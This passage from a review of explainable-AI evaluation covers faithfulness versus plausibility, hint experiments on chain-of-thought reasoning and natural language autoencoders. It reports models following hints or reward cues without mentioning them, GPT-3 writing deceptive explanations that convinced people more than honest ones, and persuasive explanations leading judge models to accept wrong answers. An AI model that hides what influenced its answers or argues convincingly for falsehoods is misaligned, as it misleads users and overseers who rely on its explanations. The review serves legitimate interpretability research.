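Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the experiment doesn't show that they had the same function in each network. He also chose a very simple mechanism that is useful for predicting almost any text, and he treats it as the minimum the field should be able to establish. More specialised mechanisms may recur less often, as the results from the question-forming models suggest.

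### Definition, requirement or separate aim

If faithfulness means only predictive gain, anyone who can query a model can measure it, and scores remain informative as models improve. But the word then no longer refers to how the model reached its output. An explanation borrowed from another model scores nearly as well as the model's own, and a description of the shapes-and-faces puzzle scores perfectly for a circuit that doesn't follow it. Predictive value would be a clearer name for this quantity, which is still worth measuring.

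Kim and colleagues require an explanation to pass tests of its predictions. In their system, a language model drafts an explanation of a program that plays a survival game, splits it into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. Suppose one claim is that the program made a stone pickaxe to collect iron. The system can remove the iron from the game and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, the claim is refuted. A claim that passes is corroborated but not proven, because a different test might have contradicted it.

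An evaluator model scored each explanation by using it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered situations. Predictions from the full system's explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 17% without the tests and 18% when the language model reflected on its draft and rewrote it. All three versions were about equally fluent. Some of the improvement is expected because the system selects claims by altering the game and the evaluator scores them in the same way. The comparison with rewriting still shows that the language model couldn't identify the bad claims by reflection alone.

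An explanation should be required to predict behaviour only on the inputs it covers. A correct account of how a head behaves on familiar strings may fail on new ones because the head behaves differently there. Such an account is narrow, and is false only if someone claims that it applies to all inputs. Tests that change one thing at a time can also reject true claims, because deleting one of two redundant words, for example, may leave the output unchanged. A failed prediction is therefore strong evidence against an explanation only when the explanation clearly implied that prediction.

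Li and colleagues treat prediction as an aim in its own right. They take an instrumentalist position, judging a scientific concept by the predictions it supports and not by whether it identifies a real cause. They don't claim that hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, so the ablation results don't undermine their forecasts. An engineer who needs to know which networks will fail on unusual inputs could use such a forecast without knowing why it works.

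*Position* disputes a broader version of this view, which holds that interpretability research should be judged only by success on well-chosen practical tasks. It argues that success on one task is a guide to another only if the evidence rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. Forecasts of the rule from training settings, which were very accurate before falling almost to chance, are a good example. Prediction without a mechanism can still be useful under this argument, but a forecast needs testing on the kind of shift it will be used for.

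Treating prediction as a separate aim also makes it easier to distinguish whether an explanation describes what is in a network from whether it is useful for prediction. No person could predict anything from a complete list of a network's weights, even though the list is an exact description. The number of layers is also a true description and can help with predictions, but it gives almost no information about the mechanism. The hierarchical heads exist in the network and are useful for prediction, but their causal role is a separate question. A single faithfulness score would hide these differences.

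*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* finds small sets of concepts that are enough to preserve an image classifier's output, or whose removal changes it. It checks these sets by erasing concepts from the classifier's activations. It scores their recurrence in held-out images separately from their plausibility. For plausibility, a language model judges whether each concept is relevant to the class.

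One classifier correctly labelled a set of satellite images as annual crops. The five explanations that applied to the most of these images included "fairy" and "coal", which are general but implausible. The classifier might have learned an odd association, or the direction labelled "fairy" might represent something else that is common in pictures of fields. Testing what else activates that direction might settle this, but finding more images to which the explanation applies wouldn't.

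## Human and machine judgements of whether an explanation convinces

When people reject "fairy" as a reason for labelling a satellite image "annual crops", they are judging the explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explainable AI (XAI) methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of twelve criteria.

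Researchers can ask people to rate an explanation or rank several. This is slow and expensive, so they more commonly have people mark the words or image regions that justify each label, then calculate how closely each explanation matches the marks.

### An overlap score, worked by hand

Take the film review from the removal experiments: "The critics loved this wonderful film. I doubted them, but they were right." Suppose an annotator marks "loved this wonderful film" as the reason to call it positive. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which concerns hate speech detection, uses two common scores for comparing such marks with an explanation. If E is the set of words in the explanation and H the set that people marked, then

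intersection over union = |E ∩ H| / |E ∪ H|,

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of E that is also in H, and recall is the share of H that is also in E.

The rationale "wonderful film" has two words, both among the four the annotator marked. Its intersection over union is 2/4, or 0.5. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.5, so its F1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The rationale "but they were right" shares no words with the annotator's marks, so its intersection over union and F1 are both 0. But in the removal test, deleting "but they were right" changed the model's label, while deleting "wonderful film" had little effect. The annotator was still correct, because she was explaining why the review is positive rather than what the model needed to label it positive.

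Annotators also disagree with each other about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* includes a score that gives more weight to words that more annotators marked, instead of requiring them to agree on one set. An explanation scores well if it ranks words that most annotators marked above words that only one did.

### What a high score can mean

A dictionary of emotional words would mark "loved" and "wonderful" in this review and score 0.5 for intersection over union, the same as an explanation that marks "wonderful film". It would get this score for every model, including one with random weights, because the words it marks don't depend on the model. The edge detector that did well on the Pointing Game also works without using the model.

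A high score can also have a harmless cause, which is that the task leaves few sensible ways to get the right answer. A model that classifies film reviews accurately has to respond to words that express an opinion, and annotators mark those words for the same reason. A faithful method would then produce explanations that match the annotators' marks, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether its cause is harmless.

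*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* goes further and argues that an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness are independent. Plausibility compares the explanation with human annotations, while faithfulness compares it with the model, so one score should reveal nothing about the other. This claim is too strong, because it assumes that the annotations carry no information about the model. If a model learned a task from human labels and does well on varied inputs, people's reasons are some guide to what it uses. They are a much worse guide when the model has learned a shortcut, as the husky classifier did, which is when an engineer most needs the explanation to be right.

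Few studies directly compare plausibility and faithfulness scores. *LExT* (2025) scored several language models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored well on both measures, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored badly on both. BioMistral and MMed-Llama3, two models adapted for medicine, gave highly plausible explanations with poor faithfulness, especially BioMistral. These two results show that a model's explanations can be plausible even when most of them are unfaithful. The other four models are only weak evidence that the two qualities go together, because a more capable model could easily do better on both for unrelated reasons.

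According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), Fayyaz and colleagues reported in 2024 that feature attributions were both more faithful and closer to human rationales than explanations that language models wrote on request, a result now mainly of historical interest. A method that people find more convincing may therefore also be more faithful, but researchers have to measure both qualities to find out.

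### Reasoning that convinces other models

When Pal and colleagues gave one model's reasoning to others, as described earlier, agreement on medical calculations rose from 25% to 66%. The five models, including the one that wrote the reasoning, had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On a second set of tasks, in which models had to infer an instruction from five examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%.

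Accuracy on the medical calculations rose much less than agreement did. The models averaged 29% without any reasoning and about 40% with the most helpful shared reasoning. At that accuracy, both models can have been right in at most about 40% of pairs. Since 66% of pairs agreed, at least a quarter of all pairs must have agreed on a wrong answer.

Training a model can make other models agree more often when given its reasoning, without making their answers more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical calculations by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. They then gave each model's reasoning to the five original models. With reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With reasoning from a small Llama model, both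 agreement and accuracy rose.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to judge reasoning about ten of the calculations. The reasoning came from two single models and two combinations of models. Participants rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they were that they had understood, then ranked the four sources from most to least understandable. Sources whose reasoning produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did, but these results are based on only four sources.

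None of the questions was about how the model had reached its answer, so the study did not test faithfulness. For the most popular source, two models, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, proposed candidates for each sentence, and a third, GPT-OSS-20B, picked the one it scored as most predictable. Because no single model wrote the finished text, it can't be a record of how any one model reached an answer. Participants still ranked it significantly above reasoning that DAPO-Qwen-32B had written alone, though the other combination was much less popular. Combined texts of this kind also produced the most agreement between models. An explanation can therefore transfer well between models and seem plausible to people even when there is no single model for it to be faithful to.

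### What readers think the reasoning shows

People may find a model's reasoning easy to follow and still misjudge which steps influenced later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 people, who read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple mathematics problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Levy and colleagues had determined the right answer by deleting the earlier sentences one at a time, letting the model continue, and checking whether the meaning of the later sentence changed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

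In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. A reader might well pick the sentence that restates the problem, which includes the 60 metres.

Like other removal tests, this method can miss sentences that the model uses. If the restatement is deleted, the model can still get "60 m" from the original question, so the deletion changes nothing even if the model normally uses the restatement. Some of the participants' answers that were marked wrong may therefore have identified sentences that the model did use. The experiment still shows that people can barely predict the effect of removing a sentence, though many would expect to be able to after reading the reasoning.

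People can also prefer an explanation that had no connection to the model's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed participants DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Some participants saw the reasoning R1 produced before answering, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants said yes for 83.0% of V3's arguments and 56.5% of R1's reasoning. R1's reasoning may not have been faithful either, but V3 was given only the question and the answer.

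### People who accept wrong answers

Palod and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations help people spot mistakes. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
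|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table supports this only in part. Acceptance of wrong answers was higher with one-sided arguments, but acceptance of right answers rose by more. R1's reasoning did not change acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones by almost 15 points, so people who saw it judged more answers correctly than people who saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides seem best for catching mistakes. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 4 or 7 points could easily be due to chance.

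In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no type of explanation made their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive language did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

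People may need to learn the right answers before they can discount a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable advantage for the model that had been right.

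People can still be persuaded by an adviser they know is unreliable. In the first of the four experiments, participants who had the always-wrong model and received feedback rated it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things. It still persuaded them 61% of the time on the last question, which they had been unsure about. The model could respond to objections in these conversations, and they were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a written explanation that people read once.

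*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested written explanations from GPT-3. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines, before and after the model labelled each one true or false. The researchers generated deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 complete "This is false because..." for true headlines and "This is true because..." for false ones. These explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. GPT-3 is much older than current models, so the result doesn't measure what AI can do now, but it does show that a model did not need to be very capable to argue convincingly for a falsehood.

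### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, which often come with explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judge models that can read images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The image always contained enough information to check the answer. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them and right for 84.

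Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. One kind was reasoning that a model had produced along with the answer. Another was a plain justification that it had written afterwards, and a third used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats. Averaged over the judges, the results were:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
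|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If R_wrong and R_right are the two rejection rates, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, then

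ability to discriminate: d′ = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right),

threshold for accepting: c = ½[z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)].

A lower c means the judge accepts more readily. For the average rates in the table, reasoning lowers c from −0.46 to −0.88, while d′ changes only from about 0.5 to 0.6. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated both values for each judge and averaged them. Overall accuracy shows little of this change. It fell by less than two percentage points, because the extra right answers that judges accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

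Two controls suggest that the content of the explanation was responsible. Vague text that could have accompanied any question made the judges slightly less willing to accept the answer, and reasoning borrowed from another question made them much less willing. Human raters scored how much each text read like reasoning for the answer, giving the convincing explanations an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the controls 1.9. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive language did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted.

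The largest drop in rejections of wrong answers came in a separate test with 12 judges and 120 questions about objects in photographs. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without explanations and 57.5% with a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the judges rejected 50.3%, a total drop of 22.7 percentage points. The box only showed where the named object was, and was equally accurate for right and wrong answers.

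The judges varied a great deal. In the main test, judges with freely available weights rejected about 20 points fewer wrong answers, while two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. Explanations also convinced some judges to accept wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not for every model.

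The study measured how the models judged answers, so it doesn't show how well they would rate explanations. It does show that when a model judges an answer and its explanation together, a convincing explanation can raise the grade of a wrong answer.

### Should explanations aim to convince?

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or train explanation methods, even if the explanations are reasonably faithful. Its main concern is convincing explanations of wrong predictions, which it calls misleading explanations. If a method makes every explanation as convincing as possible, it will produce more of these, and users who discover them may lose trust in the whole system.

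The paper also proves that such a method can't help a person and an AI do better together than the better of them would alone. Suppose the person accepts the AI's prediction with probability s, whether or not it is right, and otherwise uses her own judgement. Then

team accuracy = s × AI accuracy + (1 − s) × person's accuracy.

This is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person 70% and s is 0.9, the team is right 79% of the time. But if the person accepts 95% of the AI's right predictions and only 50% of its wrong ones, and their own accuracy is 70% in either case, the team is right about 86% of the time. The paper concludes that explanations should be more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

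The theorem assumes that acceptance doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, which may be too pessimistic about real explanations. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw R1's reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a larger gap than without an explanation. Cai and colleagues' judges came closer to meeting the assumption, because explanations shifted their threshold for accepting answers without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

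In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to the incentive that plausibility creates. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and usually does not want to be persuaded that it was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system with a selector that picks words from a film review and a predictor that receives only those words. The developers train the selector to pick words that people would give as reasons. The review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

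The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and the prediction would change to positive if the film were about Hawaii. But people rarely give a country's name as a reason, so the selector instead passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which labels the review negative. This explanation is faithful by the usual standard, because the predictor saw nothing else. It is also plausible, but it conceals the prejudice that decided the outcome. Training for plausibility produced this concealment, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem.

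The case for plausibility as a criterion starts from the fact that people can't use an explanation they don't understand. Pal and colleagues argue that a useful explanation must be both accurate and understandable, so that a new reader draws the intended conclusions from it. But an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies by relying on the flowers in the picture. A heat map over the petals might confuse people, but with a caption saying that the classifier used the flower, they would understand the explanation at once and see that the classifier's reason was bad.

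Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal also depends on how people read explanations. They tested selector-and-predictor systems and found that the positions of the selected words alone often revealed the prediction. For one system and a set of film reviews, a classifier that saw only the positions was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor could therefore be using the positions while readers assume that it uses the words. Jacovi and Goldberg want developers to work out what readers will take an explanation to mean, then build the system so that this interpretation is true. In their alternative, the model first predicts from the whole text, and the system then picks words that lead to the same prediction by themselves. Readers can safely take those words as support for the prediction, but not as everything that influenced it.

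This approach needs evidence about people, but ratings of how convincing they find an explanation are the wrong kind. Levy and colleagues come closer to the right kind by asking readers what they think the text did and checking whether they are right. The prediction experiments in the previous section do something similar for the model's behaviour.

Plausibility is a more reasonable criterion when the explanation isn't mainly about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg include learning and teaching among the purposes of human explanation. A student learning a medical calculation needs steps that she can follow and that make sense to her, and it hardly matters whether the model reached its answer the same way. A teacher choosing explanations for a class would still need to check that the steps are medically correct, but could ignore faithfulness.

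## Tests of what language models say about themselves

A self-explanation is harder to test than a heat map or a circuit because the model being explained also writes the explanation. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to give coherent, helpful answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training and the models' habit of agreeing with users tend to make self-explanations convincing. The training doesn't directly reward a model for describing its own computation correctly.

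Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how it reached the answer. If so, it could only give reasons that usually accompany such answers. Their claim may be too strong, because a model's own explanations predict its behaviour slightly better than other models' explanations do.

People also give reasons that can't be right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and then asked them to explain their choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. Tests of language models need a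 similar record of what influenced the answer.

A model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, can influence the answer as well as explain it, because each new word depends on the words before it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text reports what influenced the answer.

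Researchers investigate the first question by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, the answer often stayed the same. The answer may not have depended on the written steps, or the model may have detected the mistake and disregarded it. A chain of thought can pass this test and still omit something that influenced the answer. For example, if a user says she thinks the answer is B, the model may write a weak argument for B and then answer B. The answer depends on the argument, but the argument doesn't mention the user's opinion.

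### Adding a hint

In the hint experiment, a researcher investigates the second question by adding a known influence. She asks the model a question and records the answer, then asks again with a cue, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the answer changes, she checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

In an example from Cheah and colleagues, a model has to choose why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it picks "to be helpful". When the researcher adds one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model switches to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention that the secrecy suggested a selfish motive. An explanation that still described Jordan as generous would omit what changed the answer.

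Miles Turpin and colleagues used hints to test chain-of-thought reasoning in 2023. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, did the same with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In both studies, models followed hints that their reasoning never mentioned.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added to the instructions a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward's influence is unusually clear here, because it is hard to think of another reason to give an even number when asked for an odd one. But this is a single prompt, and Fraser-Taliente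 and colleagues found that the behaviour was brittle, so the test doesn't show how often the model fails to mention such influences.

### What a missing mention proves

If a cue changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have played a part. For example, the model might have needed both the word "secretly" and the fact that the report belonged to a colleague to conclude that Jordan wanted credit. An explanation that mentioned only that the report was a colleague's would then give one of the real reasons and omit the other.

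The omission doesn't show that the model was hiding anything either. The model may have had no information about the cue's effect, or may have had the information without stating it.

The scoring can also miss mentions, because Cheah and colleagues searched each explanation only for the inserted word and its grammatical variants. They would not count "he didn't want anyone to know" as a mention of "secretly". They also counted a cue as influential only if the answer changed, so a cue that raised the model's probability for an answer from 55% to 95% would count as having no influence.

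A model's mention of an influential cue is weak evidence by itself that its explanation is faithful, because a model that mentioned every cue, influential or not, would mention that one too. Even a model that mentioned only the cues that influenced its answer might leave out other influences that nobody tested.

### Biases that nobody planted

A planted hint may have little in common with the biases that affect ordinary use. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, is about detecting influences that language models don't mention. Cheah and colleagues cite it as evidence that models write convincing justifications for decisions produced by hidden biases or shortcuts.

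Comparing realistic cases can reveal such a bias without an added hint. In the car dilemma from the prediction experiments, for example, swapping the men and women changed GPT-5.2's choice, and its stated principle of not intervening could not explain the change. This approach still requires someone to vary the right feature, since the explanation would have looked fine without the swap.

### Training models to report influences

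Cheah and colleagues tried to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to report what influenced them. They used two kinds of cue, random words inserted into the question and statements of someone's opinion about the answer. For each model, they assembled equal numbers of questions where the cue changed the model's answer and questions where it didn't.

One measure of faithfulness is the correlation between whether a cue changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned the cue. Suppose 100 cues change the answer and 100 don't. If a model mentions 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, the correlation is about 0.41. A model that mentioned every cue, or none, would score zero.

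The training used reinforcement learning. The model received a question with a cue and its own answer, and wrote 16 explanations. An explanation received a reward if it mentioned a cue that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. The algorithm then made the higher-reward explanations in each group more likely.

The correlations were near zero before training. After training, they rose to 0.54 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen for random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for opinions. Cheah and colleagues also trained models on labelled examples to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. They report the same scores for opinions on that task, 0.66 and 0.61, so one of the two sets may be a mistake.

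The models that learned to answer "yes" or "no" often left the same cues out of their explanations and wrote that the word had not affected their decision. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to report it in its explanations. The result also counts against the view that models have no information about how they reach their answers, at least after training.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to new datasets, with correlations of up to 0.69, but hardly at all to new kinds of cue. Llama trained on random words scored 0.18 on opinions, but training it on opinions didn't carry over to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues take Llama's result as a sign that the model partly learned a general rule about reporting influences. But only one of the four tests showed transfer, and the effect was modest,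 so a habit of mentioning a particular kind of cue explains most of what they found.

Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to label which cues were influential, and didn't update these labels as training changed the model. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions changing to match the old labels rather than from better reporting. They didn't measure this effect, or whether the models became worse at the tasks. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they reported no influence, which leaves less for a human overseer to check.

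Cheah and colleagues didn't test the trained models with a different measure of faithfulness, which might have given different results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that two published faithfulness metrics could disagree substantially, so a high rank on one doesn't guarantee a high rank on the other. They had four models explain the correct answers to benchmark questions that the models had got wrong, then used the explanations each metric ranked highest as examples in prompts. The choice of metric affected which explanations were used and how much they helped. The scores are weak evidence about ordinary self-explanations, because the models weren't explaining their own answers.

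### Do the standard tests fit?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests aren't suitable for self-explanations. They start from the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified.

The model assumption is that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. But a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one run isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful. The prediction assumption relies on comparing similar inputs, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. The linearity assumption justifies deleting words to see whether they mattered. But language models sometimes still predict a review's sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, apparently from general knowledge, and sometimes refuse to answer when the altered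 text looks strange.

Variation between runs is a problem for a hint experiment that runs each question only once. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, two runs of the same question will give different answers 42% of the time, even without a hint. Cheah and colleagues avoided most of this variation by having the model always pick its most probable next word.

Another solution is to repeat each question. Suppose the model answers B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one. Ignoring sampling error, the hint must account for at least 50 of those 80 answers. If only 10 of the explanations mention the hint, at least 40 left it out even though it changed the answer. The researcher can't tell which 40, because some of the runs would have produced B anyway. The researcher can therefore measure how often a model leaves out a hint, but can't judge a single explanation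 with confidence.

The argument about deleted words is weaker. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that if deleting the words an explanation is based on doesn't change the prediction, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But as with other removal tests, the prediction could also stay the same because the text contains a second sufficient reason for it.

They conclude that researchers should also evaluate whether self-explanations help people make good decisions, which they call actionability. They insist that actionability can't replace faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But some of their own proposals depend on faithfulness less than this suggests. In one, a language model lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor, who can check the evidence herself regardless of how the list was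 produced. Faithfulness matters much more when a model makes the decision itself and an auditor wants to know why.

### Turning activations into words

A natural language autoencoder tries to describe a model's internal state without asking the model to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one layer for one word) and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

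The verbalizer receives the vector in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and a final linear step turns its output into the rebuilt vector. If h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many inputs, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

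The verbalizer produces nonsense at first, so researchers begin by training both copies on summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each activation. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use and penalizes it for drifting too far from its initial writing style. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

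These descriptions can suggest causes that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

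The researchers also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time. In the odd-number experiment, editing the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward made the model more likely to give the odd number it had been asked for.

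### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words were more reliable. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion with another method.

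Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones do. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

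Lek and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were useful. A judge model read only a description and had to pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options. It was nearly always right, even though most of the claims were false or had no support in the text:

| Model | Autoencoder | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released by Anthropic | 98.0% | 92.6% |
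| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released by Anthropic | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA is their own version, with a different reward. They point out that the usual reward depends only on the average of the vectors that fit a description. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions did, so the best possible reconstruction is no better than before. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector as well as the description. If the noisy copy could have come from a vector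 pointing either right or up, "horizontal" rules out up, which improves the reconstruction and raises the verbalizer's reward.

This reduced the share of unsupported claims in all three models without losing much useful information, but most claims were still unsupported. The judge compared each claim with the text and not with the model's internal state, so it could mark a correct claim as unsupported, such as a statement that the model was planning to write "rabbit" when nothing in the text so far suggested it.

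In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) first trained an autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions written by Claude, then ran the usual reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. On texts outside the training set, only 0.7% of this autoencoder's claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for one that started from normal descriptions. Their reconstruction scores were 0.68 and 0.70, respectively.

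This may be largely because Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, which is about the last word, scored 0.67. The false claims may also have helped, because they tended to stay close to the subject and the reconstructor could learn what they corresponded to.

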